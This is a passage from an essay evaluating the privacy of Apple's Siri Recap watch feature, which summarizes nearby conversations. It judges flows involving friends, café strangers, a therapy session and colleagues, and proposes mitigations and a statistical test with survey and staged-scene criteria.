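The friend's words are the hardest to judge. Apple's best argument here is its comparison of a recap to notes a person might jot down after a conversation. People don't usually announce that they keep a diary, and most would accept that a friend might write in one. A recap is also less detailed than Joan's archive of searchable transcripts, and it normally disappears within a week. A wearer with a poor memory could get a lot from it.

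But the missing speaker labels protect a friend very little, because after a conversation between two people the wearer knows who said what. The friend also can't correct mistakes in the summary. Keeping a diary takes effort, so people write down what struck them, whereas the watch summarizes everything within range. The arguments for and against this flow are fairly evenly balanced, and telling the friend takes almost no effort, so the flow is acceptable if the wearer does so. Someone who gives the diary comparison more weight could accept the flow even if the friend isn't told.

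The comparison fails for strangers, because nobody can jot down what they didn't hear, and some of the details in Cox's summary were new to him. He gained nothing he wanted, while the customers lost some control over who knew their plans. The flow was also unfair to them because they had no chance to refuse it. A café is a place where people can talk near others who aren't paying attention, and a device that records and summarizes their conversations works against that purpose. All of these considerations count against the flow, as they did for the OkCupid release.

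Apple could answer that the harm to any one stranger is tiny, because the summary names nobody unless a speaker did and the wearer will probably never meet the people in it. That is a good reply for a large airport but not for a neighborhood café, where the wearer may know whose girlfriend it was. The evidence is also not decisive, because some café customers didn't mind being recorded. It is also uncertain whether the law protects loud talk in public, though Weinstein (2026), in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio*, thinks the feature looks legally problematic in many American states.

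The therapy session is easier to judge. People tell therapists things they can't yet tell their partners, often about those partners. If clients thought a watch in the next room might summarize a session, some would say less, and the treatment would suffer. The error in the summary could have caused a second harm by leading Cox to believe something about his partner's mental health that nobody had said. Apple asks wearers to consider the people around them when conversations might be private. That makes the wearer responsible, but the wearer may not know the session is within range.

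A shared record of a meeting can help everyone, but a private one gives its owner an advantage in later disputes, as Joan's transcript would. Apple gives "only at work" as an example schedule, which would turn the feature on in the setting where people's silence is least likely to mean agreement.

Most of Apple's protections no longer apply once a summary moves to another app. Copying it into a private notebook mainly removes the time limit, so an evaluator can treat the copy like the friend's words. Sending it to a shared document or another company's chatbot adds recipients the friend never considered.

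Live Rewind belongs with the friend's words, although it produces exact quotations. It serves the same purpose as asking "Sorry, what was that?", each use takes a deliberate gesture, and the text normally disappears in under a minute. It is probably acceptable if people can hear its chime. According to Bot Mutiny, however, people in the middle of a conversation sometimes couldn't hear it, and in one café neither could Cox. Saving the text changes this assessment, because a saved quotation from a quarrel can be used against the other person later and doesn't show what came before those 15 seconds.

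### What would change the verdicts

A signal that other people can notice would help friends and colleagues most. The watch notifies the wearer when a scheduled recap starts or stops, but Fortuna objects that the person across the table sees nothing. Apple has already built a chime and an animation for Live Rewind, so it could give Siri Recap something similar. If people reliably noticed the signal, the second and fifth flows would meet their main condition without depending on the wearer's manners, though an employee would still need a safe way to object. Strangers would benefit less, because a café customer would have to notice the signal and then stop talking or move, and the partner in the next room would not benefit at all.

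Cutting retention from seven days to one would leave the verdicts on strangers and therapy unchanged, because Cox could read about the barista after ten minutes. It would reduce what a thief or a suspicious spouse could find on an unlocked phone, which worries Privacy Guides because a week of summaries can reveal a lot. For the sixth flow, it would be useful to limit saving and exporting summaries that contain other people's talk, but then nobody could copy a colleague's list of tasks into a calendar.

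Keeping only the owner's speech, as CONCORD does, would nearly eliminate the third and fourth flows and reduce the second and fifth. But Apple would have to teach the watch to recognize its wearer's voice, which it has so far avoided, and the recaps would have only one side of each conversation. A less drastic version would use the voice only to check that the wearer is taking part, and discard any conversation in which the wearer never speaks. The watch would then keep the friend's side but discard the customers' holiday plans. It would also discard the therapy session, unless Cox happened to be talking nearby. People who want summaries of lectures would no longer get them automatically, but could start the feature by hand.

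Siri Recap already has a weak form of place rules, because the wearer can limit it to certain locations. If Apple excluded the home unless everyone living there agreed, that default would have covered the therapy session and the phone call but not the café. Some places also set their own rules. *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (Six Colors, 2026) describes a gym whose handwritten signs forbid live streaming and ask members who film themselves to keep others out of the picture. The watch can't read these signs, so the gym still depends on the wearer to follow them.

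The verdicts would be worse if Apple added speaker labels, kept full transcripts or turned the feature on by default. The record of the friend's words would then start to resemble Joan's archive, and telling the friend might no longer be enough.

### A test that the feature could fail

A test needs survey answers as well as recordings. The survey should cover people who spend a lot of time with a wearer, such as partners, friends and colleagues; people who talk within earshot of strangers in cafés, shops and trains; and therapists, doctors and their patients. Wearers can answer about their own words, but they shouldn't decide the other rows.

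Researchers could survey companions with Iachello and colleagues' cards, if each card shows the kind of summary Siri Recap would have made. They could interview strangers in cafés while wearing a watch with Siri Recap switched off. With 300 respondents from a group, at least 167 would have to accept an information flow before the researchers could say with reasonable confidence that most of the group accepts it.

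The testers should record paid actors and consenting volunteers rather than risk a real therapy session on a test. Each script would contain invented facts that the testers can search for in the recaps.

| Scene | Correct result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer types in a café while staff and customers talk | No recap | Any invented fact from their talk |
| Actors play a therapy session, first behind a closed door, then on a video call in the same room | No recap | Any invented fact |
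| Housemate takes a phone call in the next room | No recap | Any invented fact |
| Four friends have dinner, and one talks about someone absent | Topics and plans, correctly stated | A false statement about anyone |
| Six colleagues hold a meeting, and one asks to speak off the record | The decisions | The remark made off the record |
| Wearer watches videos on a phone | No recap | Events from a video presented as the wearer's own |
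| Wearer uses Live Rewind during a noisy conversation | Everyone at the table notices | Someone doesn't |

The most important measure is the share of conversations the wearer isn't part of that leave at least one detail in a recap. Like the violation rate for chatbots, it counts a single leak as a failure. Suppose a wearer is near ten such conversations a day, or 300 a month. At a rate of 5 percent, details from 15 of them would end up in recaps. At 1 percent, the number would be three, which is still more than the strangers would choose, but a microphone in a crowded room can't avoid every leak. A reasonable rule is that the feature fails unless testers can show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. That takes 299 scenes in a row without a leak, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one scene leaks, they need 473 scenes in total.

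The beta that Cox wore would almost certainly fail. He reports that it summarized at least four conversations he wasn't part of: two or more in the café, the therapy session and the phone call. Even if he had been near 100 such conversations that weekend, a device with a 1 percent rate would have only about a 2 percent chance of summarizing four or more. The calculation treats the conversations as independent, which weakens it because the four took place in about two rooms. Cox was also more likely to write the article because the watch had done badly. Still, the evidence against the beta is strong enough that Apple should have to produce its own count.

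The 1 percent limit is a judgment, and it is too generous for the therapy scenes, where a single leak should fail the feature or at least keep it off at home by default. For false statements about other people, a limit of one in twenty seems defensible, with the people who spoke judging which statements are false. The chime should fail if more than one person in ten misses it.

Testers also need to find out whether the recaps help the wearer. Half the volunteers could use Siri Recap for a week while the other half went without it, and everyone could then answer questions about their own conversations. If the recaps didn't improve their answers, the evaluation of interests would include no benefit to the wearer, and even the friend's mild objections would be enough to reject the feature. MacRumors' verdict suggests that this outcome is possible.

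Outsiders can run all of this without Apple's help, because the survey needs no access to the software and the scenes need only a supported watch and phone. They should repeat the scenes after each watchOS update and occasionally between updates, since Apple could change the models on its servers without updating the watch.
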